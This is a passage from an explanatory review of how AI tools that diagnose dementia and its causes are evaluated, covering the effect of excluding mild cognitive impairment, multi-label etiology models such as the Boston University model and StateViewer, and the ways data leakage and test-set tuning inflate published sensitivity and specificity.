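Leaving out the MCI category removes the 272 people who have MCI, along with 74 cognitively normal people and 27 people with dementia whom the tool labelled as having it. Together they make up 42% of the sample. The tool misclassified only 12 of the remaining 508 people. Sensitivity for dementia rises from 69.1% to 95.7% because the 27 people with dementia who were labelled as having MCI, and who probably had milder dementia, no longer count as missed. False positives also fall, because 33 of the 42 people wrongly diagnosed with dementia had MCI. Without them, 88% of the tool's dementia diagnoses are correct, compared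 with 61% in the full sample.

This calculation uses one model's answers, and a classifier retrained for two diagnoses would give somewhat different results. Of the 609 people who were normal or had dementia, the three-way tool classified 101 as MCI, and the retrained classifier would have to answer "normal" or "dementia" for each of them. If its other answers stayed the same, its accuracy on the 609 would be 81.4% if it got all 101 wrong and 98.0% if it got them all right. It would probably classify most of the 74 normal people among the 101 correctly, since they are likely to resemble other normal people more than people with dementia. It is harder to predict how it would classify the 27 with dementia.

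Merging diagnoses has a milder effect. It can never lower accuracy, because it only stops some errors from being counted. "Dementia or not" no longer counts 190 confusions between normal and MCI, and "impaired or not" no longer counts 60 between MCI and dementia. But both tasks still include the people who are hard to classify, and the tool still misses about three in ten of the people it should find.

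### What the pooled figures measure

The best-known summary figures for brain scans come from studies that left out the middle group. *Comparative Diagnostic Accuracy of AI-Assisted Fluorine-18 Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography* (2025) combined the results of 38 studies of AI tools that read MRI scans or FDG-PET, which shows how much glucose the brain uses. It included only studies that separated people with Alzheimer's disease from normal controls.

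| Scan | Pooled sensitivity | Pooled specificity |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 88% (86–89%) | 92% (90–93%) |
| FDG-PET | 90% (88–92%) | 93% (91–94%) |

The 95% confidence intervals in brackets are narrow, but they describe the uncertainty about an easy task. The FDG-PET figures reach the 90% sensitivity and specificity that the blood-test guideline sets for a confirmatory test, but they do not meet its standard, because it applies to people with measurable impairment who are checked for amyloid. The studies in this meta-analysis compared only people at the two ends of the range of impairment.

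The pooled figures may be somewhat too high even for the easy task. The researchers say they may have overestimated performance by favouring each study's best results. MRI studies they rated low quality also had higher sensitivity and specificity (91% and 95%) than those they rated better (87% and 91%).

Reviewers of diagnostic tests have long treated this kind of selection as a flaw. *Innovations in dementia screening*, a review of virtual-reality tests, explains that reviewers use the patient selection section of the usual checklist, QUADAS-2, to check whether a study avoided inappropriate exclusions and a case-control design, in which researchers compare people already known to have the condition with people known not to. *Machine learning applications in vascular neuroimaging for the diagnosis and prognosis* applied the checklist to AI studies of dementia and found that patient selection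 was by far the most common source of high risk of bias, in 19 studies, because they used case-control designs or did not disclose enough.

Studies can avoid the problem simply by keeping people with MCI in the comparison group. *Diagnostic Accuracy of 10/66 Dementia Protocol in Fijian-Indian Elders*, a study of a dementia assessment in New Zealand, did so because excluding them would have made the assessment look more accurate than it was.

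### Speech in four languages

The gap also appears in tools that analyse speech. *MultiConAD* (Shakeri, Farmanbar and Balog, 2025) merged 16 collections of recordings and transcripts in English, Spanish, Chinese and Greek. The speakers described pictures, retold stories or listed words, among other tasks. The researchers trained standard classifiers on the text, first to separate people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, and then to separate three groups by adding people with MCI.

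The best accuracy was 0.90 for two groups, in Chinese, and 0.74 for three groups, in Greek. These figures are not directly comparable because the languages differ, so the next table compares the tasks within each language. It also shows the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common diagnosis in the test set.

| Language | Best two-way accuracy | Always the most common diagnosis | Best three-way accuracy | Always the most common diagnosis |
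|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 90% | 67% | 68% | 42% |
| English | 83% | 58% | 66% | 41% |
| Spanish | 80% | 66% | 62% | 51% |
| Greek | 78% | 75% | 74% | 65% |

Adding MCI lowered the best accuracy by 17 to 22 points in three of the languages, but by only four points in Greek. The Greek drop was small because only 13 of the 101 test transcripts came from people with MCI, while 66 came from people with Alzheimer's. On the two-way task, the Greek tools were only three points more accurate than always answering "Alzheimer's". The Greek three-way accuracy of 0.74 is therefore a weak result, even though it is the highest in the study. Each best accuracy is the highest from 24 combinations of text processing, classifier and training data, so all of these figures are probably a little optimistic.

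Shakeri and colleagues consider missing an impaired person worse than a false alarm, and report how often the three-way tools classified people with MCI or Alzheimer's as healthy. For one type of classifier, trained on each language separately, the rate for the two diagnoses combined was 78% in Spanish, 37% in English, 24% in Chinese and 6% in Greek. The Spanish tool labelled most people healthy whatever their diagnosis, yet its accuracy was 61%. The Greek tools had a low rate of missed cases but often classified healthy people as having Alzheimer's.

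Training on all four languages lowered the rate to 63% in Spanish but raised it to 48% in English. Shakeri and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to the difficulty of telling MCI from healthy ageing, a distinction the two-way task did not include.

### The case for two-way tasks

Many clinical decisions have two options, such as whether to order a scan, refer a patient or start a drug. The blood tests that the FDA has cleared are also used for a two-way question, whether amyloid pathology is present, and they are useful without sorting patients into stages.

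There are also good practical reasons to start with an easy task. If a new method cannot separate people with dementia from healthy people, it is unlikely to detect MCI, so a two-way test is a quick way to reject methods that don't work. Some datasets include few or no people with MCI. Diagnoses of MCI are also less certain, so a developer might reasonably train a model on clear cases to avoid doubtful labels, provided the test includes everyone.

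These arguments support two-way answers and early experiments, but they do not justify testing only on the extremes and presenting the result as diagnostic accuracy. Two-way tasks can also be difficult. *Development and validation of machine learning models with blood-based digital biomarkers* describes a tool that analyses blood samples. It separated people with MCI from healthy people with 88.8% sensitivity and 86.4% specificity, but its sensitivity and specificity for separating MCI from Alzheimer's were only 75.8% and 72.6%. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because the MCI and healthy samples came from different cohorts and the model could have learned differences between the cohorts.

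### How errors multiply along a chain

A developer can also build a three-way diagnosis from two-way decisions. Tanzi and colleagues did this in the model that combines tau PET with blood tests, one of the four in their combined tool. The model first estimates p₁, the probability that a person is impaired, and then p₂, the probability that the impairment is dementia and not MCI. The probabilities of the three diagnoses follow:

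probability of normal = 1 − p₁

probability of MCI = p₁ × (1 − p₂)

probability of dementia = p₁ × p₂

If both p₁ and p₂ are 70%, the probability of dementia is only 49%, though each step favoured it. (For its final answer, the model compares p₁ and p₂ with cutoffs chosen on separate validation data.)

A person with MCI or dementia gets the right diagnosis only if both decisions are right. The counts for the 881 people show where the errors occurred.

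| True diagnosis | Right at the "impaired?" step | Of those, right at the "dementia?" step | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 361 of 512 (70.5%) | not needed | 70.5% |
| MCI | 166 of 272 (61.0%) | 129 of 166 (77.7%) | 47.4% |
| Dementia | 94 of 97 (96.9%) | 63 of 94 (67.0%) | 64.9% |

The overall figure is the product of the two before it. For example, the figure for MCI is 0.610 × 0.777 = 0.474. Tanzi and colleagues give a balanced accuracy of 71.9% for the "impaired?" decision and 81.2% for the "dementia?" decision, but only 61.0% for the two decisions in sequence. Quoting 81.2% on its own would be misleading, because it applies only to people already correctly identified as impaired.

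In use, a mistake at the first step also changes who reaches the next one. The model wrongly passed 151 normal people on to the "dementia?" step, where they made up 37% of the 411 people classified. That step can only classify people as having MCI or dementia, so it was wrong about all 151. The researchers had trained the PET part of that step only on people with MCI or dementia.

However, splitting the diagnosis into steps did not make it harder. Tanzi and colleagues' one-step model, which used only tau PET to choose among all three diagnoses, had a balanced accuracy of 60.6%, almost the same as the chain's. The chain found more of the people with MCI (47.4% against 39.7%) but fewer of those with dementia (64.9% against 69.1%). This is not a clean comparison, because the chain also used blood results. A one-step tool has to make the same distinctions, and the chain mainly makes it easier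 to see which one fails. The chain's accuracy was less stable, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the five test groups, compared with 1.6 for the strongest single model, which Tanzi and colleagues attribute to the cutoffs and the small number of people with dementia.

A chain of two-way decisions can suit a clinic for other reasons. The clinic can use a cheap test for the first decision and an expensive one for the next, and can set the cutoff at each step according to the harm that errors there would cause.

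The multiplication works differently when both steps look for the same condition, as in triage followed by confirmation. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, half of them with amyloid, the triage tool gave 450 true positives and 125 false ones. Suppose those 575 people take a confirmatory test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity instead of a scan, and that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Then 405 people with amyloid and about 12 without it still test positive, so the two tests together have a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 97.5%. The second test removes most of the false positives but also adds to the missed cases. Both effects are smaller if the two tests tend to misclassify the same people. A clinic that needs to miss very few people would therefore need a first test with sensitivity well above 90%.

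### When does a two-way result answer a real question?

A two-way task is realistic only if the clinic could know, before using the tool, that a patient belongs to one of the two groups. To know that a patient is either normal or has Alzheimer's dementia, a doctor must already have ruled out MCI, which takes much of the assessment that the tool is supposed to support. In a memory clinic where half the patients have MCI, a tool with only those two answers would have been tested only on the kinds of patients who make up the other half, but it would be used on everyone. It would give each person with MCI one of the two labels, and the published sensitivity and specificity can't be used to predict which.

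Some two-way questions have an answer for every patient. "Dementia or MCI?" can, because cognitive tests may already have shown that the patient is impaired. "Dementia or not?" and "impaired or not?" do if the study excluded no one, and so does "amyloid or not?" among people with symptoms. "Will this person's MCI become dementia within three years?" also has two possible answers for everyone who is followed for that long, but it is among the harder tasks in the literature. Resen and colleagues cite a tool that was 84% accurate at distinguishing dementia from normal cognition but only 62% accurate at predicting which people with MCI would progress.

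A developer who has built a tool to distinguish dementia from normal cognition can find out how it would behave in a clinic by running it, unchanged, on people with MCI and counting how many it classifies as normal and how many as having dementia. If it classifies most of them as normal, it might be useful for detecting established dementia but not early disease. If it classifies many of them as having dementia, its specificity in a memory clinic will be much lower than the published figure.

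## Can a tool tell Alzheimer's disease from other causes of dementia?

A diagnosis of MCI or dementia describes how impaired a patient is. A memory clinic also needs to know the cause, which largely decides the treatment. Anti-amyloid drugs can help only people with amyloid. Lewy body dementia often causes hallucinations and the stiff, slow movement of Parkinson's disease. Patients with it usually see movement-disorder specialists, and some antipsychotic drugs can make them dangerously ill. Patients with vascular dementia, which results from strokes or damaged blood vessels, need stroke care. Some causes are treatable. Halamka and Cerrato, in *Deciphering the Puzzle of Dementia*, give vitamin B12 deficiency and medication as examples. Surgeons can sometimes help people with normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, by draining the fluid.

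Many people with dementia have more than one cause for it. In *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data*, Xue, Kowshik and colleagues (2024) assembled records for 22,063 people with dementia, which list 29,716 causes, or about 1.35 per person. A second cause can change the treatment even when the first is certain. For example, vascular disease alongside Alzheimer's can raise the risk of the brain swelling and bleeding that anti-amyloid drugs sometimes cause.

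### Marking several causes at once

A tool that can assign only one label cannot be fully right about a patient whose dementia has two causes. A multi-label tool gives a separate yes-or-no result for each cause, so it can mark several or none. Its sensitivity for a cause is the share of people with that cause, alone or in combination, whom it marks as having it. Its specificity is the share of people without that cause whom it does not mark as having it, whatever else they have.

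Suppose a tool assesses 100 people with dementia. (The numbers are invented.)

| True cause | Tool: Alzheimer's only | Tool: Lewy body only | Tool: both | Tool: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's only | 49 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| Lewy body only | 3 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Both | 8 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 20 |

The tool detects Lewy body disease in 28 of the 40 people who have it, a sensitivity of 70%. It wrongly detects the disease in 9 of the 60 people without it, giving a specificity of 85%. For Alzheimer's disease, the sensitivity is 95% and the specificity is 70%. The 20 people with both diseases count towards both sensitivities.

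These four figures don't show how often the tool gets the complete set of causes right. It does so for 73 people, but for only 11 of the 20 who have both diseases. It names at least one true cause for 93, but that measure is very easy to score well on. A single-label tool that called all 20 people with both diseases "Alzheimer's", and made no other mistakes, would name a true cause for everyone and still miss half of the Lewy body disease cases.

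### The Boston University model

Xue and colleagues, at Boston University, built a multi-label model with 13 yes-or-no outputs, three for stage and ten for cause. They used data from 51,269 people in nine cohorts. The inputs were MRI scans and 391 other items, including medical history, medication, laboratory results and cognitive tests. During training they hid random parts of each person's record, so the model learned to work with incomplete information. A team of neurologists defined the ten causes partly by who would treat the patient, which is why Parkinson's disease dementia and dementia with Lewy bodies share a category.

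The reference standard was the clinical diagnosis in each cohort's records. The researchers trained the model on seven cohorts and tested it on held-out NACC participants, ADNI and the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running community study in Massachusetts. They measured performance on the ten causes only in the NACC group, so the main results for causes come from the same collection that supplied most of the training data.

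For the ten causes, the pooled AUC was 0.96 and the simple average of the ten separate AUCs was 0.91. Average precision, which also depends on positive predictive value, was 0.70 when pooled and 0.36 as a simple average. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the model may do better on some diagnoses than others. They argue that averages weighted by how common each cause is (0.94 for AUC and 0.73 for average precision) support the model's use in practice, where some causes are more common than others.

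The main text gives these averages and leaves the figures for single causes to a supplement, but it includes enough to calculate an upper limit for Alzheimer's. Xue and colleagues compared the probabilities of Alzheimer's that the tool gave to people with and without the disease as a cause of their dementia, and reported the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). Among 4,085 people with dementia, this gap was 0.57. Sensitivity and specificity can add up to at most 100% plus this gap, or 157%, so their average for Alzheimer's was at most about 78.5% at any threshold, which is much less impressive than a pooled AUC of 0.96.

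Among 1,486 people with MCI the gap was only 0.09, so the average was at most 54.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Xue and colleagues cite this result in support of using the model for early detection. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but far too small for a doctor to judge from it whether Alzheimer's is causing a particular patient's MCI.

### How common causes lift the averages

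A program that used no information about the patient could still get a high pooled AUC. Suppose it gave everyone with dementia the same ten scores, one for each cause, with the highest for Alzheimer's, the next for frontotemporal dementia, and so on down to prion disease, the rarest. Its AUC for any single cause would be 0.5, the same as guessing, but with the numbers of patients in Xue and colleagues' data, its pooled AUC would be 0.87.

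A useless program can get a high pooled AUC because this measure compares every true pairing of a person and a cause with every false one. The program can win most of those comparisons by giving everyone a high score for Alzheimer's, which is common, and a low score for prion disease, which is rare. The Boston model's 0.96 is therefore much closer to a useless program's score than it looks. Its simple average of 0.91 is better evidence that it has learned something about most of the causes, because a useless program would score 0.5 on that measure.

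Pooled specificity is even easier to raise. A program that labelled everyone with dementia as having Alzheimer's, and gave no other labels, would make 4,717 false positives out of a possible 190,914. Its pooled specificity would be 97.5%, and 92.3% of all its yes-or-no answers would be right, although it would miss every case of the other nine causes.

The next table shows how the mix of patients affects what a positive result means. The last column assumes that a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for every cause.

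| Cause | People with it | Share of people with dementia | Positive results that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 17,346 | 78.6% | 97% |
| Frontotemporal disease | 3,076 | 13.9% | 59% |
| Psychiatric conditions | 2,700 | 12.2% | 56% |
| Vascular disease | 2,032 | 9.2% | 48% |
| Lewy body disease | 2,003 | 9.1% | 47% |
| Other conditions | 1,234 | 5.6% | 35% |
| Infections, metabolic disorders, drugs and alcohol | 808 | 3.7% | 25% |
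| Brain injury | 265 | 1.2% | 10% |
| Normal pressure hydrocephalus | 138 | 0.6% | 5% |
| Prion disease | 114 | 0.5% | 4% |

A tool with a low predictive value can still be useful for a rare cause. If a positive result raises the chance of normal pressure hydrocephalus from 0.6% to 5%, a doctor may reasonably look at the MRI scan again.

The figures for rare causes are also very uncertain. The test group included about a fifth of the NACC participants with dementia, so it probably contained only about 23 people with prion disease. If a tool found 21 of them, its sensitivity would be 91%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%.

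### Mixed causes, biomarkers and autopsies

The Boston model was worse at identifying combinations of causes than single causes. For pairs of causes, the AUC averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, with the highest value for Lewy body disease with a psychiatric condition. For Alzheimer's combined with both vascular disease and a psychiatric condition, the AUC was 0.73. Average precision for pairs ranged from 0.08 to 0.60. Xue and colleagues tested only combinations with at least 25 cases, which they calculated would limit the variance of the AUC to 0.01. At that limit, the AUC could still be off by about 0.2 in either direction.

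They also compared the model's probabilities with PET scans. People whose scans showed amyloid, tau or reduced glucose use had higher Alzheimer's probabilities, on average, than people whose scans did not. The strength of this link matters more than its statistical significance. For amyloid in NACC, the published test statistic implies an AUC of about 0.79. (A sample of 440 people contains at most 220 × 220, or 48,400, pairs of one person with amyloid and one without, and the model ranked about 10,300 pairs in the wrong order.) A blood test that meets the guideline's standard for confirmation, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, has an AUC of at least 0.90. The comparison is a little unfair because the model was trained on clinical diagnoses, not amyloid results.

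The researchers compared the model's probabilities with autopsy findings in people who had died, generally within about three years of their diagnosis. The probability of Alzheimer's rose with the amount of plaques and tangles. The probability of a frontotemporal cause was higher in people with TDP-43, and the probability of a vascular cause was higher in people with small old strokes. These are differences between groups, so they don't show how often the model's diagnosis of an individual patient would match the autopsy findings.

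### The model and the neurologists

Xue and colleagues gave 12 neurologists 100 cases from NACC: 15 cognitively normal people, 15 with MCI and 7 for each cause of dementia. The neurologists saw the same kinds of information as the model and scored each of the 13 labels from 0 to 100. The paper reports that AI assistance raised their AUC by an average of 26% in relative terms (for example, from 0.70 to 0.88), with the largest gains for prion disease and brain injury.

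However, the neurologists never saw the model's output. Xue and colleagues calculated each "AI-assisted" score by averaging the neurologist's score with the model's probability. They did the same for seven neuroradiologists, who scored 70 dementia cases from MRI scans and basic personal details, and found an average gain of 16%. The results suggest that the model's output contains information the doctors lacked or did not use. They do not show how doctors would use it, since a doctor might ignore a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one.

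The model may also have had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of diagnoses from the same collection as the test cases. With seven cases per cause, each case found raises sensitivity by 14 percentage points, and finding six of the seven gives a confidence interval from 49% to 97%.

Kolachalama (2025), in *Multimodal AI for Biomarker and Etiological Assessment of Dementias*, describes the laboratory's more recent work on mixed dementias and incomplete records. This work also addresses the underlying biology by estimating whether a patient's amyloid and tau PET scans would be positive.

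### StateViewer and the nine types

Different dementias reduce the brain's use of glucose in different regions, and Mayo Clinic's StateViewer uses these patterns in a single FDG-PET scan to help tell them apart. *Latent space projection of brain FDG-PET creates a powerful classifier*, an early account of the approach, describes compressing each scan into a small set of numbers, so that scans with similar patterns lie close together. The tool then finds the labelled scans closest to the new patient's. If most of them came from people with Lewy body dementia, that is a likely diagnosis.

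Barnard, Botha and colleagues (2025), in *An FDG-PET-Based Machine Learning Framework*, developed the tool on data from 3,671 people from three research studies and Mayo's routine patients. Each person was scanned within 2.5 years of being diagnosed with one of nine syndromes or classed as unimpaired, and that diagnosis was the reference standard. The researchers used nested cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out some people for testing and chooses the tool's settings from the rest, and then tested the tool on ADNI.

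The abstract reports a sensitivity of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.93 for detecting the nine syndromes, apparently as averages. It gives no specificity, no separate figures for each syndrome or for mixed cases, and no comparison with autopsies. Mayo Clinic (2025) announced that the tool had identified the type of dementia in 88% of cases, which most readers would take to mean that its first answer was right 88% of the time. A sensitivity of 89% need not mean that, because the tool can offer more than one answer. According to the review *The Evolving Role of FDG–PET in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, StateViewer offers up to three possible diagnoses, depending on the thresholds the user sets. If specificity were 85% for each syndrome, a patient with one syndrome would get an average of 0.89 correct diagnoses and 8 × 0.15, or 1.2, wrong ones.

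An average over nine types can also hide large differences between them. In September 2026, *Distinct and shared multimodal neuroimaging patterns in clinical frontotemporal dementia syndromes* reported on models that sort frontotemporal syndromes. The FDG-PET model had a sensitivity of at least 89% for three of them, including progressive supranuclear palsy, which affects balance and eye movement. It identified only 56% of people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia and 27% of a mixed group with other language disorders. These figures come from a different tool than StateViewer, but from the same type of scan and some of the same diseases.

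StateViewer's nine types are patterns of symptoms, and several can share a cause. Halamka and Cerrato's chart lists four syndromes under Alzheimer's pathology, including posterior cortical atrophy, which mainly disturbs vision. A tool that separates posterior cortical atrophy from typical Alzheimer's is therefore usually separating two forms of one disease. The distinction may help a family plan, but it would not by itself change whether anti-amyloid drugs are worth considering.

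Newer research uses the same scans to estimate the underlying pathology. *A model of brain function to predict tau across Alzheimer's disease* (October 2026) describes a model trained on 1,088 people that estimates Alzheimer-type tau from FDG-PET. It classified tau as low or high with 79–95% accuracy. The researchers also tried it on 264 patients with varied diagnoses, but only 28 had a tau PET scan to check it against. Autopsy is a firmer check, though usually on few people. *Machine Learning Models of Voxel-Level [18F] Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography Data* (2025) reports a good result for predicting progressive supranuclear palsy in 137 people who had autopsies, 42 of whom had the disease.

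### A test on ordinary hospital scans

The most demanding recent outside test used scans from routine care. Leming and Im (2025), in *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset*, trained a model on 11,015 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and tested it on 6,662 patients from another Boston hospital and from outside sites. The model can use up to 14 images per patient, of whatever kind the hospital took. Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 for Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia, to 0.94 for MCI.

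Most of the large test set could show little about whether the tool can tell one dementia from another, because only 1,504 of the patients had dementia under the study's broad definition. The others were 42 years old on average, compared with about 70 or more for patients with each specific dementia. The AUCs appear to compare patients who had each diagnosis with patients who did not, so many of the comparisons would have been between an older person with dementia and a younger person without it.

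Leming and Im balanced ages during training and penalised the model for using age, sex or type of scan. They also measured how well a program could do with those details alone. The images raised the AUC by 0.28 for Lewy body dementia, 0.22 for Pick's disease and 0.15 for vascular dementia, which is good evidence that the model found signs of disease in the scans.

The test included only 26 people with Lewy body dementia and 9 with Pick's disease. With nine cases, an AUC of 0.82 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.99. The diagnoses came from hospital record codes, which are less reliable than a specialist's assessment or an amyloid test. The model identified images unlike those in its training data, and its AUCs were higher when those images were excluded.

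Narrower tools have not done clearly better. The 2026 review *Multimodal neuroimaging and AI integration in cognitive disorders* lists an EEG tool that separates Lewy body dementia from Alzheimer's with 72.2% sensitivity and 85.7% specificity. This result, like that of the EEG study of frontotemporal dementia discussed earlier, suggests that cheap recordings carry some information about the cause of dementia, but not enough to determine it.

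### Does a ranked list help doctors?

Developers can fairly reply that doctors do not need a tool to choose the one right cause. Xue and colleagues argue that a probability for each cause helps a doctor decide which to investigate first, and that this suits patients who have more than one. If a tool gives Alzheimer's a probability of 50% and Lewy body disease 40%, a doctor who sees only the label "Alzheimer's" would not know that the tool rated Lewy body disease nearly as likely.

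The best evidence for StateViewer is a study in which radiologists distinguished posterior cortical atrophy from Lewy body dementia, which are hard to tell apart on brain scans. Halamka and Cerrato report an AUC of 0.84 with the standard method, 0.92 with StateViewer and 0.94 with both. Barnard and colleagues found that readers with the tool had 3.3 times the odds of a correct diagnosis. Mayo Clinic's announcement described this as "up to three times greater accuracy", but odds are not the same as accuracy. If readers were right 75% of the time without the tool, 3.3 times the odds would make them right about 91% of the time.

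In this study, unlike the Boston comparison, doctors used the tool. But the study covered only one pair of diagnoses, and a radiologist in a clinic does not know in advance that the diagnosis is one of two.

An older tool, PredictND, has had a trial closer to ordinary practice. It names the most likely type of dementia and gives a measure of confidence. *Data-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Dementia Using Multiclass Disease State Index Classifier* describes its evaluation on 504 patients from Amsterdam. The review *Potential New Approaches for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* reports that it reached a balanced accuracy of 82.3% in that evaluation. Clinicians at several European sites then used it with 747 patients. They changed the diagnosed cause in 13% of cases, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The study included only 20 people with Lewy body dementia,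 23 with vascular dementia and 34 with frontotemporal dementia, so it could have missed a real improvement for those groups. Still, it is worrying that the clinicians became more confident in their diagnoses without a significant gain in accuracy.

None of these studies gave some doctors a ranked list and others a single label, so the claim that the list is better is plausible but untested. A useful test would measure how often the list includes each of the less common causes when it is present, and how many wrong causes the doctor has to rule out. Measuring only how often the list includes a true cause would be less useful, because in Xue and colleagues' data a fixed list of "Alzheimer's, frontotemporal, psychiatric", given to every patient with dementia, would do so at least 79% of the time.

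## How do flaws in testing inflate the published figures?

A test shows how a tool will perform on new patients only if the tool has learned nothing from the people in the test. Data leakage happens when information from the test cases, or from the correct diagnosis, reaches the model before the test. It usually raises both sensitivity and specificity, because it makes people with and without the condition easier to classify.

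### One person on both sides of the split

Developers train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. An MRI scan contains a hundred or more thin slices, and many tools treat each slice as a separate image. If a developer trains on a random 80% of all the slices, almost everyone in the study will have slices in both the training and test sets. Neighbouring slices of one brain look nearly identical, so the model can recognise the brain and repeat the diagnosis it learned for that person, without finding any sign of disease.

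Suppose a tool's true sensitivity and specificity are both 70%, but it recognises the person from training in nine out of ten test slices. If it gets all of those right and 70% of the rest, its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. The same leak occurs when developers divide EEG recordings between training and test sets by segment, because all of one person's segments share that person's brain rhythms and electrode positions.

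In *Convolutional neural networks for classification of Alzheimer's disease*, Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2020) reviewed MRI studies that used the standard type of neural network for images, and judged that more than half may have had data leakage. They then trained their own networks, dividing the data by person and leaving the test sets untouched until the end. These networks did no better than a simpler, older method.

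Yagis and colleagues (2021) measured how much data leakage inflates accuracy in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks*. They trained three networks on MRI slices, dividing the data into training and test sets once by slice and once by person. Dividing by slice raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on the OASIS dataset and 29 on ADNI. They also randomly assigned diagnoses to people in a dataset derived from OASIS. Accuracy was about 50%, the level expected by chance, when they divided by person, but about 96% when they divided by slice, which the networks could only have achieved by recognising people from the training data.

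Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN*, found a similar gap in a copy of OASIS from the dataset-sharing website Kaggle, which has 86,437 slices from 366 people. Their slice-based model was 99.19% accurate when they split the data by slice and 79.25% when they split it by person. About 78% of the people in this copy have no dementia, so the second figure is roughly what a program would score by labelling everyone dementia-free. The model's macro F1 was 0.435, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for such a program, so it had learned a little.

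The Kaggle copy lists 285 people as non-demented, but only 135 people in the original collection have a dementia rating of zero, so at least 150 of them must have no rating. OASIS's *Cross-sectional MRI Data in Young, Middle Aged, Nondemented and Demented Older Adults* gives an age range of 18 to 96. If the unrated people are mostly young, a model could do well just by telling young brains from old ones.

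Sifat and colleagues' main model uses whole scans of the 235 people with ratings, and they confirmed that nobody appeared in two sets. Its accuracy was 72.34%, compared with the 57% that would come from labelling everyone non-demented, and its AUC was 0.778. The result is believable, but they report no sensitivity or specificity, only that the model recognised people without dementia more reliably. The people with dementia were about eight years older on average, so some of the model's accuracy may reflect age.

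Nirjala and Patel (2026), in *HybridDualPathNet*, report a bigger drop for a tool that separates Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and healthy people. Its accuracy was 98.25% when they divided Kaggle images at random, and 73.4% when they added ADNI scans and divided those by person. Sensitivity fell from 97.4% to 92.5% for Alzheimer's and from 98.7% to 57.9% for healthy people, most of whose misclassified slices the tool labelled as Alzheimer's. They attribute the drop to the removal of leakage, but three other things complicate the comparison:

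- They still divided the Kaggle images at random, because those images carry no patient identities. Accuracy on that part was 91.2%.
- The ADNI scans look different from the Kaggle ones, so the lower accuracy there (59.2%) is partly the effect of a new source.
- The ADNI part of the test has 1,580 slices, but the whole ADNI sample came from 47 people with about 213 slices each. The test slices must therefore come from only seven or so people.

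The confidence interval they give, 71.2% to 74.6%, is far too narrow, since it appears to treat every slice as an independent case.

### Copies and repeat visits

Developers often enlarge a dataset by adding altered copies of each image, for example rotated by a few degrees. This is harmless if they add copies only to the training set. Suppose instead that a developer makes five versions of each of 100 scans and then puts a random 20% of the 500 images in the test set. For any test image, the chance that the other four versions are also in the test set is about two in a thousand, so the model has trained on a slightly different version of almost every test image.

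SMOTE's artificial cases, which blend two real ones, cause the same problem. The effect is largest for the rarest diagnosis, which needs the most copies. If a developer expands 64 images of moderate dementia to 3,200 and then sets aside a fifth for testing, only about 13 of the 640 test images are real. The reported sensitivity for moderate dementia then mostly measures how well the model recognises blends of its own training images. Specificity rises too if the developer has also copied images of people without the condition.

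Repeat visits are harder to notice. ADNI and similar studies scan the same volunteers over several years. If a person has three scans and the developer randomly assigns 80% of all scans to training and 20% to testing, each of that person's test scans has a 96% chance of sharing the split with at least one training scan of the same person. With two scans per person, the chance is 80%. The brain changes little between visits and the diagnosis usually stays the same, so the overlap again raises the model's scores on people with and without the condition, and lowers them only on the few whose diagnosis has changed.

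A dataset with one visit per person can still contain several scans of the same person. Nicolae and Mocanu used only first-visit scans from ADNI but had 1,075 scans from 982 people. They kept each person's scans together when they split the data. OASIS includes 20 people whom the researchers scanned again within 90 days.

### Choosing the threshold or the model on the test set

Even if no person's data appears in both the training and test sets, a developer can leak information by making choices after seeing the test results. The simplest example is choosing the threshold. Suppose a tool's score is pure noise, and the developer tests it on 30 people with the disease and 30 without, then reports the results at the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. On average, the mean of those two figures will be about 57%, although the true value is 50%. With 10 people in each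 group it would be about 62%, and with 100 about 54%.

Published accuracy is also inflated when developers use the test set to choose among models and then report the winner's score. If 20 tools are all truly 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 90% on a test of 50 people, but about 82% on a test of 1,000. Real models tend to make similar errors, so the gain is usually smaller, but developers may try hundreds of versions, which increases it. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing among models on a validation set, a group of people separate from the training and test sets, and using the test set only once.

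Many EEG researchers use leave-one-subject-out testing, in which they train a model on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for every participant. Mostafa and colleagues did this in 2025 and reported 99.8% sensitivity and 96.3% specificity for distinguishing people with Alzheimer's from healthy people. But Miltiadous and colleagues, in a review of EEG studies, found no sign that Mostafa's team had tuned the model's settings separately within each round, so the team may have chosen the settings using data from the people they tested.

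Two studies with the same first author, Zheng, may show how specificity rises when measurements are chosen using data from the people later used for testing. The 2024 study, which Miltiadous and colleagues rated as sound, had 97.2% sensitivity and 75.9% specificity. The 2025 version chose its measurements before testing, by how closely they matched the diagnoses, apparently using everyone's data. It had 94.4% sensitivity and 96.6% specificity. The methods differ in other ways, so this choice may not explain the whole change.

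### Inputs that contain the diagnosis

Suppose a study classes people as impaired if they score below 26 out of 30 on a memory test, and a developer gives a model both their brain scans and their test scores. The model only has to learn the cutoff to reach 100% sensitivity and specificity, without using the scans.

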